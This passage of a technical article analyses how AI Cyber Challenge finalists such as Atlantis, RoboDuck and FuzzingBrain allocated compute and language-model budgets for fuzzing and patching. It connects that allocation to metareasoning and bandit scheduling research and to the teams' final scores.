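The best reason to change the weights arose on targets that concerned a recent code change, because only flaws that the change introduced or exposed would score, and many harnesses might never run the changed code. Atlantis-C used a test that took little compute to find such harnesses. It compiled each harness before and after the change, with settings that made the compiler delete code the harness could never reach. If the two versions were identical, the change couldn't affect that harness, so Atlantis-C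 disabled the harness.

A more thorough analysis could take hours, as it did on SQLite in the team's experiments, and could wrongly rule out a harness, as happened with curl. The team started fuzzing straight away and ran the analysis alongside. As results came in, the scheduler could stop giving turns to harnesses that seemed irrelevant. A language-model agent also read the change, picked out a few important lines and gave them priorities, which helped settle cases where the results conflicted.

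The scheduler also responded to failing tools. LibAFL was the team's fastest fuzzing engine but fragile. If it crashed more than ten times in one turn, Atlantis-C set that task's weight to zero and replaced the task with one that ran the same harness on AFL++, which was slower but more stable. If AFL++ failed too, libFuzzer took over.

Atlantis-Java reallocated its machines only once, and only on targets that concerned a code change. It began with one machine for each harness. After two hours, or sooner if its analyses had converged on an answer, it moved machines to the harnesses that could reach the change. If only one of three harnesses could reach it, all three machines could end up working on that harness. On a twelve-hour target that covered a whole code base, each machine stayed with its original harness to the end.

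At a smaller scale, Atlantis-Java also tracked calls to dangerous functions, such as those that run operating-system commands. For each call, its tools first searched for a test input that reached it, then tried to make the call misbehave. They dropped the call if thorough analysis suggested that nobody could exploit it.

Some of these rules respond to a lack of results, which none of the known rules in Mechanical Phish did. Atlantis-C, for example, treated a fuzzer as stuck if it had saved no new inputs for two minutes. A tool then sent a recent input and details of the fuzzer's progress to a language model and asked for variations that might get further. In the example of two targets, where fuzzing target A had produced nothing for two hours, this rule would have given A more help rather than taking its machines away.

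Another part of Atlantis-C tested each input for up to one second. If the program was still running, Atlantis-C stopped the test and moved the input to a second queue, which it returned to only when it was otherwise idle. An input that kept a program busy for 25 seconds could count as a proof of vulnerability, but waiting that long for every slow input would have held up thousands of others.

Atlantis could therefore adjust its work within a target in several ways, but it had little means of comparing open targets with each other, because each manager handled only one. If the curl manager had machines on a hopeless harness while the Wireshark manager was short of them, no component that Kim and colleagues describe would move them across. Meister, the scheduler in Mechanical Phish, had ranked jobs for every program in one list. Atlantis had no equivalent, so it is harder to identify a single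 component that set the system's priorities.

Team Atlanta wanted its bug-finding groups to differ as much as possible, so that a fault in one was unlikely to disable the other. It didn't choose between time-based and space-based allocation on evidence that one was better. Atlantis-Multilang produced most of the proofs that Atlantis submitted, but it also relied more on language models and altered the programs less, so its success can't be attributed to how it allocated its machines.

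### RoboDuck's ranking of possible flaws

RoboDuck used static analysis and language models to look for suspicious code. This could produce tens of thousands of reports on one target, most of them wrong. According to Theori, about 99.9% of the reports from Infer, one of the tools RoboDuck used, were false alarms.

A worker agent could investigate a report by reading the surrounding code, for about $0.50. Investigating all 10,000 would cost $5,000, more than five times the average model budget for a target. RoboDuck therefore ranked the reports first. It had a language model label each report with a single word, "likely" or "unlikely", and used the probability the model assigned to each word. Because the answers varied, it repeated the question several times to produce a score between 0 and 1.

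Scoring a report cost about $0.001, so scoring the whole batch of 10,000 would cost about $10. RoboDuck then sent the top 20% to worker agents, unless it reached a spending cap for the target first. Sending the top 2,000 reports would cost another $1,000, which is still more than an even share of the model budget. On a target with many reports, RoboDuck could therefore reach the cap before it had sent the full 20%.

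RoboDuck's ranking comes closer to estimating what a piece of work is worth than any of Meister's known rules. Meister ranked jobs by the state of the game, while RoboDuck ranked reports by how likely they were to be real. RoboDuck didn't estimate how many points a flaw would earn or how much it would cost to prove, though these may not have varied enough to justify the trouble. The ranking could also be wrong. If a report of a real flaw came 2,001st, RoboDuck would never send an agent to investigate that report, though its fuzzers might still find the flaw.

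RoboDuck spent money to save time on the reports that survived. It gave each one to three agents, running on Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, which tried to produce a proof in parallel. As soon as one succeeded, RoboDuck stopped the others. It also started work on a patch without waiting for the proof. Some of this work was bound to be wasted, but on a six-hour target every hour saved was worth half a point for the patch alone.

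RoboDuck economised elsewhere by reusing code and delaying some builds. Before an agent can test an input, it needs code that puts the input into the format the harness expects. RoboDuck saved this code so that every agent working on the same harness could reuse it. It built some versions of a project in advance and others only when a tool needed them.

One Python program managed all of these jobs, including thousands of workers running at once. It controlled access to scarce resources, mainly model calls and machines for running code. RoboDuck rented a fixed number of these machines, whereas Atlantis added more as targets arrived. Theori chose a fixed number because it made costs predictable and because no engineer could step in if automatic scaling went wrong. However, a fixed pool may be too small when eight targets are open and too large when only one is.

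### FuzzingBrain's parallel strategies

FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, relied on trying many approaches at once and kept the rest of its design simple. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes its language-model strategies, and Zhang and colleagues count 23. Each was a separate script that prompted a model in its own way. Twelve were for whole code bases, eight for recent changes, two for static-analysis reports and one for projects without harnesses.

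The team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain spread its work over about 100 machines, according to its website. A central coordinator divided each target into jobs, one for each combination of harness and sanitizer, so a project with 50 harnesses and three sanitizers would produce 150 jobs. The coordinator queued the jobs and assigned them to workers. If a worker failed, another could take over its job without submitting the same result twice.

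FuzzingBrain's coordinator slowed the flow of new jobs when all the workers were busy. The system also had to handle model companies refusing its requests. If thousands of jobs immediately switched to another company's model, they would overload that one too, so FuzzingBrain made each job wait before trying another model. It also adjusted how many jobs could run at once.

According to the website, each model's success rate, cost and delays influenced where requests went. The sample code beside this description always tries Claude first, then GPT, then Gemini, and returns the first answer that passes a check. It doesn't use the results of earlier calls to change this order, though the finished system may have used something more elaborate.

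Splitting work by harness and sanitizer doesn't require knowing where the flaws are. But a project with 50 harnesses creates far more jobs than a project with one, whether or not it contains more flaws. If every job got equal treatment, the first project would take most of the machines. The website mentions spending limits for each strategy, which would hold down the cost of model calls but wouldn't by themselves correct this imbalance.

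### Buttercup, Artiphishell, BugBuster and Lacrosse

Accounts of the other four finalists describe their components in more detail than the exact order of their queues, but they show several ways of controlling costs.

Trail of Bits, which built Buttercup, controlled much of the cost of model calls through its choice of models. Zhang and colleagues report that the team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because its engineers believed a cheaper model would be good enough if they broke the problem into sufficiently clear steps. Kim and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the models Buttercup relied on. For patching, separate agents looked for the cause of the flaw, planned a fix, wrote it and examined failures, so the design of the workflow already determined much of the allocation.

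Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish, built Artiphishell. Chin and colleagues counted 53 separately built software packages in Artiphishell and one in RoboDuck. Shellphish wrote its own platform to start these components on demand and pass results between them, similar to the job cycle in Mechanical Phish. Like RoboDuck, Artiphishell ranked suspicious code, but it combined weighted votes from several analysis tools and models instead of using a single model's score.

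BugBuster, built by the team 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models for supporting jobs such as writing initial inputs, so most of its bug-finding drew on the cloud budget. The team borrowed from BandFuzz, a research system that learns how to divide time among fuzzers, but replaced the more sophisticated parts of the techniques it adopted with simpler ones. BugBuster's patching agent tried 16 combinations of settings, varying the randomness of the model's answers and the information in the prompt.

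Lacrosse used a task distributor written in Lisp to coordinate fuzzing, analysis and patching. In describing it, Zhang and colleagues cite FUZZBUSTER and FuzzBOMB, earlier systems that treated choosing the next tool as a reasoning problem. Lacrosse's patching component tried cheaper models first and moved to more expensive ones when they failed. This saves money if the cheaper models often succeed, but if they rarely do, the failed attempts add cost and delay.

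Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw, only one of which could earn points, before it ran out of resources and crashed. A limit on repeated work, such as the one Atlantis placed on patch requests, might have left resources for other jobs, although Zhang and colleagues don't establish exactly which resource ran out or which component used it.

### Four types of rule

The finalists' rules fall into four rough types. Fixed quotas and fixed priorities are both set in advance, the first as a limit and the second as an order. An event-triggered rule starts or stops a job in response to an event such as a crash. The fourth type adjusts the effort given to a task using information gathered during the run. Most of the systems combined several types, and the table lists only some of the rules as examples.

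| Type of rule | Atlantis | Other finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota | Percentages for each module, spending limits on keys, 30 minutes for each patch | RoboDuck's top 20% and spending cap for each target |
| Fixed priority | Slow inputs wait until the main queue is empty | FuzzingBrain's sample code tries Claude, then GPT, then Gemini; Lacrosse tries cheaper models first |
| Event-triggered | A new target starts a manager; a new proof starts patching | RoboDuck stops two agents when the third succeeds; Artiphishell starts components on demand |
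| Adjusted by results during the run | Unspent money passes to later targets; harnesses that can't reach a code change lose their turns | RoboDuck investigates the reports with the highest scores; FuzzingBrain adjusts the number of jobs running at once |

The last row covers very different kinds of adjustment. FuzzingBrain cut the number of running jobs when machines and models were overloaded. RoboDuck's scores estimated the chance that a flaw was real, which relates more directly to the purpose of the contest.

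Unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, no allocator could respond to the team's actual score, because the organisers settled the points after the run had ended. They tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams and reviewed it by hand. During the run, a system could check whether a submission had passed the automatic tests, so a scheduler could count accepted proofs and patches, but not the points they would finally earn.

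## When does sharing out computation become a decision problem of its own?

Each time a machine became free, a system could work out which job would earn the most points on it, instead of following preset quotas and priorities. That calculation needs its own inputs, can be wrong, and uses computing power itself. AI researchers have studied such calculations since at least the 1980s under the name metareasoning, or reasoning about which reasoning to do.

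### What a machine-hour is worth

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge had a scoring rule that puts a price on computing time, at least on paper. DARPA multiplied the 2 points for a proof and the 6 for a patch by:

multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A system could also submit a proof and a patch as a pair. The pair earned a bonus of half their combined value if the patch fixed the flaw that the proof demonstrated, but the team lost points if it didn't. A flaw that a system proved, patched and paired in the first minute was therefore worth almost 12 points (2 + 6 + 4).

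Suppose that targets A and B both opened three hours ago and will close in nine. The multiplier is 0.5 + 9/24, or 0.875, so a proof earns 1.75 points, a patch 5.25 and a correct pairing 3.5. If the system manages to patch 60% of the flaws it finds, an average find is worth:

1.75 + 0.6 × (5.25 + 3.5) = 7.0 points

The 60%, like the other chances in this example, is invented. If a machine-hour of fuzzing has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in A and a 4% chance in B, an hour on A is worth 0.70 points and an hour on B 0.28, so a free machine should go to A.

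Once the system has proved a flaw, an hour spent patching it is worth 5.25 points, assuming that an attempt takes one machine-hour. Patching would be worth more than fuzzing A even if only one attempt in ten succeeded. Atlantis started on a patch when it had a new proof, and with these numbers a fixed rule like that gives the right choice without any estimates. Choosing between A and B is harder because the difference in value is smaller and can reverse.

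Suppose A produces nothing at first. A simple way to revise its chance is 1/(10 + failed machine-hours), which treats the original 10% as a record of one success in ten attempts and adds each new failure. After five failures, another machine-hour on A is worth 0.47 points. After 15, the two targets are equal at 0.28, and after 16, B is the better choice. Ten machines working on A would reach that point in less than two hours. If the system revises B's chance in the same way, starting from one success in 25, a single failure on B makes the targets equal again. From then on, the machines should divide their time about evenly between them.

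The time multiplier doesn't affect this choice because it falls equally for both targets. It would matter if B had only just opened, because a find in B would then be worth 8.0 points and 12 failures on A would be enough to justify switching.

The example leaves out a penalty for inaccuracy. DARPA multiplied a team's total for each target by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the accurate fraction of its submissions. A team lost about 6% of its points for a target if half of its submissions were wrong, and about 32% if three quarters were. A careless patch could reduce the points a team received for flaws its system had already found.

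The main difficulty is obtaining the 10% and the 4%. The number of harnesses, for instance, is a poor guide. Zhang and colleagues count 63 flaws that the organisers planted in 48 scored targets. The traffic-analysis library nDPI had 55 harnesses and no planted flaws, while shadowsocks-libev, a proxy program, had one harness and five planted flaws. A scheduler that gave every harness equal time would have given nDPI 55 times as much as shadowsocks-libev, although nDPI might still have held flaws that nobody planted.

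### The value of computation

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied a more general version of this calculation to board games. A game-playing program can examine only some of the possible continuations before it has to move, so it needs a way to choose which ones. Russell and Wefald based the choice on the value of computation, which for a single step is:

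value of computation = expected value of the best action after computing − value of the best action now − cost of computing

*Learning to select computations* (2017) presents the theory as a decision problem in its own right. The state is the program's current beliefs, the actions are the computations it could run, and each computation brings a negative reward for the resources it uses. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act.

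Conitzer and Sandholm's *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* illustrates what the formula measures with a robot that can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, because it saves the cost of digging. The silver site has a 50% chance of holding silver, worth 3, and the copper site has the same chance of holding copper, worth 2. The gold site is unlikely to hold gold. Without more information, the robot should dig for silver, which is worth 1.5 on average.

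Now suppose the robot can run a perfect test for silver. Half the time the test finds silver and the robot gets 3. Otherwise, it takes an option worth 1. The average rises to 2, so the test is worth 0.5 before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. A perfect test for copper is worth only 0.25. If the robot already knows there is silver, the copper test is worth nothing, because even a positive result wouldn't change where the robot digs.

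Fuzzing differs from this example because an hour of fuzzing can produce the proof itself, as well as information about where to fuzz next. An hour on B is therefore worth more than 0.28 points, because if B turns out to be easy, the system will also spend its later hours better.

Spending didn't reduce a team's score in the AI Cyber Challenge, so the cost term for an hour on A is mainly the points that hour could have earned elsewhere. If B is the best alternative, an hour on A has a net value of 0.70 − 0.28, or 0.42 points.

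Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by valuing each step of the search as if it were the last before the program had to move. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same formula to judge a position, so its advantage came from how it chose which positions to examine.

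They also showed that the simplification does not hold in general. It has the same weakness as FUZZBUSTER's greedy choices. A scheduler that valued writing a harness as if it were the last step would never spend compute on one, because a harness finds no flaws on its own.

### Deliberation scheduling

In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) studied a problem closer to the contests, in which several tasks with different deadlines compete for one processor. They imagine a robot that has to classify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but other objects may be on their way. Dean and Boddy use the term "deliberation scheduling" for dividing up this thinking time.

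Their method relies on what they named anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still return an answer, and the answer improves with more time. A fuzzer roughly fits the description, since whatever it has found when it stops is still useful.

If each task has diminishing returns, a simple procedure works well. It divides the available time into short slices and gives each slice to the task that would gain the most from it. Dean and Boddy show that making the slices shorter can bring the schedule arbitrarily close to optimal.

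When deadlines differ, the procedure plans backwards from the last one. Suppose A closes in nine hours and B in 12. Only B can use the final three hours, so the procedure assigns those to B first. It then divides the first nine hours, counting the three that B already has. This usually gives A more of the early time than a scheduler would if it compared the two targets as they stand now. In the contest, though, points fell by the hour, so leaving B until later would have lost some of them.

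Dean and Boddy also assume that switching between tasks has no overhead, that the tasks don't affect one another and that scheduling takes negligible time. Switching did have overhead in Atlantis, whose fuzzers took time to start.

The assumption of diminishing returns holds up better, though not perfectly. Böhme and Falk (2020) argued that each further discovery takes a fuzzer more work than the last. In *CAROL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly fuzzers reached new code on nine programs, with several fuzzers sharing their useful inputs. The rate fell in 96.7% of 1,841 cases, where each case was one fuzzer in one run. On eight of the nine programs, the typical fuzzer's rate in the second half of a run was less than 5% of its rate in the first half.

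Some of this decline is inevitable, because a program has only so much code to reach. But the decline isn't always steady, because a stalled fuzzer can start making progress again when another fuzzer supplies an input that opens a new part of the program. A scheduler that stopped running the first fuzzer as soon as it slowed down would lose that later progress.

### When choosing costs more than it saves

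Without diminishing returns, the best allocation can be very hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company planning delivery routes in three cities overnight. More computing time produces cheaper routes, and the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city for any amount of time. With five hours of computing, it can save at most 2.5 units, for example by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend them all on the third city, which saves 4 units. Because one extra hour changes the whole plan, a scheduler that added an hour at a time to the most promising city would miss the best allocation.

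Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general version of this problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is sure to stay fast as the problem grows. This is true even though the company can predict everything perfectly. The problem becomes easy if returns always diminish, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out that many algorithms have a setup phase in which nothing improves. Security tools have setup phases too. Zhang and colleagues report that one Wireshark target took more than eight minutes to build, and a system had nothing to fuzz until the build finished.

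For a cyber reasoning system, uncertainty about what more computing time will produce on each target matters more than this worst case. With eight targets open and time divided into whole machine-hours, a computer could quickly find the best plan if it knew what each hour would produce. Without that knowledge, the problem is much larger, because the best choice depends on what the system might learn from each job and how it would respond. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald recognised that choosing the best sequence of computations was intractable.

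The scheduler's own running time also counts. If a machine spends one minute choosing its next job for every 19 minutes of work, the choice has to make the work about 5% more productive to break even. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) treats the division of time between reasoning and metareasoning as a problem in itself. A third level could manage the second, and so on forever. In practice, designers stop at some level and use a simple rule.

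Simple rules can still be worthwhile. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* describes random choice as the policy that needs the least computation and performs worst, and reports that methods which look only one step ahead have beaten programs with no metareasoning. For fuzzing, the overhead can be tiny. Liu and colleagues say that learning methods like theirs choose a fuzzer in microseconds, and each choice in their system lasts about two minutes.

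### Learning which fuzzer pays

These methods come from research on the multi-armed bandit problem, which is named after slot machines. A gambler has a limited number of pulls to divide among machines with unknown payouts. Always playing the machine with the best record risks missing a better one, but trying the others uses up pulls that could have gone to the current favourite. A bandit algorithm is a rule for balancing exploration against playing the favourite. In 2013, Woo and colleagues treated fuzzing scheduling as a bandit problem.

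The same idea can apply within a single fuzzer. According to *EcoFuzz* (2020), American Fuzzy Lop spends too many tests on inputs that follow common paths. EcoFuzz treats the choice of inputs as a bandit problem whose rewards change. AFLFast's power schedule had already addressed the same waste by modelling how inputs lead from one path to another.

*BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit algorithm to choose between whole fuzzers. It has ten fuzzers and, in the experiments, a single processor core. It picks a fuzzer, runs it for about two minutes, scores the result and picks again. BugBuster's builders simplified BandFuzz for their own use.

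The reward depends on branches, the points at which a program can go one way or another. BandFuzz weights each newly covered branch by the number of rounds between the fuzzers first reaching the code just before it and first taking the branch. If they reached that code in round 5 and took the branch in round 45, it counts for 40. If they did both in the same round, it counts for 0. BandFuzz scales the total to between 0 and 1, then randomly turns it into a success or a failure, so that a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success.

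BandFuzz uses Thompson sampling to choose the next fuzzer. For each fuzzer, it draws a random number from the range of success rates that would fit the fuzzer's record, then runs the fuzzer with the highest number. If a fuzzer has three successes and seven failures, its number will usually be near a third. A fuzzer that has never run could get any number from 0 to 1, so it would beat the first fuzzer two times in three. A fuzzer's numbers vary less as its record grows. BandFuzz also erases all the records every two hours, because a fuzzer's early success becomes less useful for predicting what it will find later.

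With the same eight fuzzers available to both, BandFuzz covered 16.0% more branches on average than autofz, a system that tests its fuzzers for a while and then favours those that perform best. BandFuzz also shares inputs between fuzzers more promptly, so allocation may not explain the whole gain. In a better test of allocation, replacing the bandit with random choice and keeping everything else the same reduced coverage by about 22% on four programs. Keeping the bandit but never erasing the records reduced coverage by about 8%.

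However, BandFuzz barely beat AFL++, one of its own ten fuzzers, with an average score of 95.26 to 94.46 on 21 programs. Shi and colleagues found that AFL++ outperformed the other fuzzers and that BandFuzz gave it the most time. Much of what the bandit learned was therefore to run AFL++, and a person who already knew AFL++ was the strongest could have got most of the benefit with a fixed rule. BandFuzz did better on a different measure at a 2024 fuzzing competition, coming first for detecting artificial faults.

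Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TrioFuzz* that learning methods for choosing a fuzzer's strategy often do no better than random choice. They attribute this to slow learning. The best strategy changes within minutes, but earlier systems took tens of minutes to complete a learning cycle, so they were always acting on old results. The same algorithms performed significantly better when the researchers ran them in a design that learned in under a minute.

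Liu and colleagues instead gave the scheduler more information. Their scheduler, CAROL, tracks 15 signals for each fuzzer, including how long it has waited, how long it has been stuck and what code it is reaching, and learns during the run how these signals relate to the next reward. In 24-hour runs on nine programs with known flaws, CAROL triggered an average of 34.20 different flaws, while three earlier schedulers averaged 28.40 to 29.00. Choosing the best single fuzzer for each program with hindsight would have averaged 32.00. All the schedulers received the reward that BandFuzz uses, and CAROL's advantage disappeared without the extra signals, which is fairly good evidence that the signals helped.

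Their explanation for the result is less well supported. They ranked the fuzzers by reward in each successive twelfth of a run, and the rankings barely correlated from one period to the next (0.059). But rankings from two random halves of the same period correlated no better (0.057). The order may have kept changing, or the rewards may have been too noisy to show a stable order.

The table compares these methods as decision problems.

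| Method | State | Action | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Wefald's game search | Current estimates of each move's value | Which position to examine next | A better move, minus the cost of searching | Beat alpha-beta search at Othello with fewer positions |
| Dean and Boddy's schedule | Deadlines and time already planned for each task | Which task gets a slice of time | Improvement in the task's answer | Nearly optimal if returns diminish |
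| BandFuzz, by Shi and colleagues | Each fuzzer's successes and failures since the last reset | Which fuzzer runs next | New branches, weighted by difficulty | 16.0% more coverage than autofz with the same fuzzers |
| CAROL, by Liu and colleagues | 15 signals for each fuzzer | Which fuzzer runs next | Same as BandFuzz | 34.20 flaws, against 29.00 for the next best scheduler |

Both fuzzing schedulers learn from code coverage, whereas the contest rewarded proofs and patches. Coverage changes every few minutes, which gives a scheduler plenty to learn from. The scored targets in the AI Cyber Challenge averaged 1.3 planted flaws each, so a bandit that learned only from finding those flaws would usually have seen one or two successes before the target closed. But more coverage doesn't guarantee more flaws found, and Liu and colleagues note that the two measures can rank fuzzers differently.

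### Three grades of scheduler

Schedulers differ in how much their choices can reflect what an allocation is likely to achieve, and it is useful to separate three grades.

A *rule-following* scheduler responds to each situation in a way its designers fixed in advance. The rule can still depend on results. Atlantis-C, for example, replaced a fuzzer that kept crashing, but it would keep making the same substitution even if the replacement always did worse. Meister's known priority rules also belong in this grade.

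A *learning* scheduler adjusts its choices based on the rewards from earlier ones. BandFuzz does this, and so does the rule that lowers A's chance after each failure. Such a scheduler has to use machine time to learn. It moves machines away from A only after enough of them have failed there, and it has no evidence about a new target until it has tried it.

A *predicting* scheduler uses other information as well as past rewards to estimate what an allocation would achieve. It can therefore assign different values to two fuzzers with identical records, perhaps because one has just received new inputs and the other has been stuck for an hour. CAROL can do this, but it predicts only the coverage reward from a fuzzer's next turn, not how that turn will affect later ones or how many points it will earn. FUZZBUSTER also predicted how well each tool was likely to perform before a deadline. A language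 model could in principle predict much more, although *R³-Bench* (2026), which tests models on dividing one budget among six problems, reports that they struggle.

A higher grade isn't necessarily better. A good fixed rule can beat a learning scheduler that reacts too slowly, and a scheduler that acts on a confident but wrong prediction can assign every machine to the wrong target.

CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) describes fuzzlab, an experimental system that combines all three and has found real flaws in Oracle VirtualBox and the web firewall ModSecurity. A fuzzing campaign runs for up to ten cycles by default, and fixed conditions can end it early if it stops being productive. A bandit algorithm gives more time to harnesses that keep reaching new code. A separate statistical model estimates how likely each function in the program is to contain a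 bug, and fuzzlab gives the riskiest functions an additional round of fuzzing.

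## Did the way budgets were allocated decide who won?

Budget allocation affected some results in both contests, but nobody has shown that it decided either one. In the AI Cyber Challenge, reliability seems to have mattered more. Three of the seven finalists largely stopped scoring partway through the final, while the winner, Atlantis, kept going to the end.

The most complete figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' database, the code of all seven systems, and help from the teams. About half of these researchers belong to Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis and helped fund the research with a gift. The spending figures at least have some independent support, because the runner-up published nearly the same ones.

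### What the finalists spent

| System | Final score | Cloud computing | Language models | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 3.8 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 5.5 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 6.6 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 2.0 |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 2.4 |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 2.6 |
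| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | 1.2 |

Ranking the systems by model spending gives almost the same order as ranking them by score. Only RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain change places. Spearman's rank correlation measures this kind of agreement, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

With seven systems, the denominator is 336. The squared differences add up to 2 for model spending, which gives a rank correlation of 0.96, and to 32 for cloud spending, which gives 0.43. Only seven of the 5,040 possible orderings match the scores at least as closely as model spending does, so that match is unlikely to be due to chance alone. More than one in ten orderings match them at least as closely as cloud spending does, so that correlation is much weaker evidence of a link.

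RoboDuck and Buttercup scored more points per dollar than Atlantis. Trail of Bits (2025), which built Buttercup, puts the cost per point at $151 for RoboDuck, $181 for Buttercup and $263 for Atlantis, and argues that good results don't require massive infrastructure. Cost per point matters to anyone paying for such a system, but the contest didn't reward spending less. Under its rules, it was worthwhile for Atlantis to spend $63,700 more than Buttercup and score 173.4 more points, or about 2.7 points for each extra $1,000.

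No team used up its cloud budget or its model credit. Atlantis came closest, spending 87% of its cloud budget and 59% of its model credit. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending by the seven teams at $359,000, including $82,000 on models. They could have spent $945,000. An overall shortage of money therefore can't explain the low scores, although a limit inside a system could still stop a particular job.

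### Why spending and scores rose together

The organisers released the targets in seven phases. Buttercup stopped gaining points after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth, while Lacrosse contributed only in the early ones. A system that has stopped working earns no points and makes few model calls, so an outage lowers both its score and its spending. Outages could therefore explain some of the correlation between score and spending, even if money made no difference.

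Outages also make it risky to conclude that spending on models mattered more than spending on cloud machines. Among the four systems that avoided a severe failure (Atlantis, FuzzingBrain, Artiphishell and BugBuster), ranking by either cloud or model spending gives the same order as ranking by score. Across all seven systems, cloud spending correlates weakly with score because Buttercup and RoboDuck scored well in the early phases and spent little on machines.

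The low spending may also have been deliberate. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* describes Buttercup as the best system in the first practice round, where it used only about $1,000 of the $30,000 available, but says it "crashed hard" in the second.

Success can also increase spending. In Atlantis, for example, each newly proved flaw led to more model calls to write a patch. The scores fit this explanation, since model spending has a rank correlation of 0.89 with points for patches, which language models wrote, but only 0.54 with points for proofs.

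BugBuster is the main reason for the lower figure. It spent $1,100 on models and earned 70.1 points for proofs, second only to Atlantis with 79.6. It finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Without that bug, BugBuster would probably have finished higher, and the correlation between model spending and final score would have been weaker.

Submissions also accounted for the gap between second and third place. Before penalties for inaccuracy, RoboDuck led Buttercup by about 227 points to 220. RoboDuck then lost 16.3 points and Buttercup lost 0.6. Fewer than a third of RoboDuck's patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on a few targets. The penalties moved RoboDuck from second place, which paid $3 million, to third, which paid $1.5 million.

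The seven finalists' results are not enough to separate the effect of budget allocation from other influences, because the teams also differed in size, techniques, choice of models and willingness to take risks. Each system ran the scored final once, and no two finalists differed only in how they allocated their budgets.

### What ordinary tools could find

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much basic tools could achieve without having to run a whole contest. They ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on each harness known to contain planted flaws, using 16 cores for up to six hours and stopping early if the fuzzer found every planted flaw in that harness. They repeated this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

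The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, with 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often had to follow more complicated formats, and many of the Java flaws made a program run too long or use too much memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Together, the two patching agents described earlier correctly fixed 36 of the 63 flaws.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these basic techniques reliably in the real contest would have ranked in the top three. Their conclusion covers the fuzzer and the patching agents together, and it is plausible because Buttercup came second with 28 flaws found and 19 patched. A system that found 34 would need to patch about as many as Buttercup, and some of the easily found flaws may be hard to fix.

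Many of the easy flaws also came late. Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev contained 21 of the 63 flaws, and the fuzzer could find most of those 21. The organisers had intended these projects to test patching and the handling of duplicates, and used them from the third phase onwards. Systems that failed early therefore missed some of the easiest proofs in the final.

The experiment left out the problem of allocating work across harnesses. The 24 projects had 301 harnesses, and the researchers already knew which ones to fuzz. They also tested each technique in isolation, with no competing jobs.

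Even so, fuzzing every harness would have taken only a small share of the cloud budget. If each of the 48 scored targets included all of its project's harnesses, there were about 780 to cover. Running each on 16 cores for six hours would take about 75,000 core-hours. Team Atlanta had expected $1,240 to buy about 18,000 core-hours, so this would cost roughly $5,200, or 6% of the cloud budget. The estimate excludes building the software, storing the results and patching. But it suggests that an equal split of the budget could have covered this much fuzzing for every harness, provided the system could build them all and stay running.

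Better techniques still mattered. Together, the finalists found 22 of the 29 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, and 15 of those were on targets that covered a recent code change. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, which could read the change and work out an input that would reach it. An ordinary fuzzer might have found a few of these flaws with more machine time, but extra time is unlikely to replace the models in general.

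### Where allocation cost points

The clearest example is the Wireshark flaw that Atlantis probably failed to patch because of its 30-minute limit. On the slowest Wireshark target, three full builds alone would have used nearly 25 of those minutes. Patching the flaw and pairing the patch with a proof could have earned up to 10 points, but Atlantis still won by 173 points.

For nine flaws, including the one in Wireshark, at least one of the basic patching agents could produce a fix but no finalist did. Zhang and colleagues suspect causes including missing proofs, system failures and too many proofs competing for patching time. They couldn't tell how many of the missed fixes each cause explained, because the teams had uploaded only part of their logs.

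Artiphishell may offer more direct evidence about budgets. According to Zhang and colleagues, its builders said they had misconfigured its model budget, and it spent only $2,900 of the available $50,000. Artiphishell had other faults too, so nobody knows how many points it lost because of this mistake.

More computing time doesn't always help, either. One harness for the PDF library PDFBox contained six flaws that made the program run too long or use too much memory. Once a fuzzer had found one of the easier ones, it kept triggering that flaw and couldn't get past it. A temporary patch for the known flaw might have let the fuzzer continue, but no finalist tried this.

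Some failures involved both allocation and reliability. The newest version of the study by Zhang and colleagues gives more detail about Lacrosse, which produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. According to the team's post-mortem, the machine hosting the main scheduler ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Nothing else in Lacrosse worked without the scheduler, but this doesn't show whether its decisions about what to run were any good.

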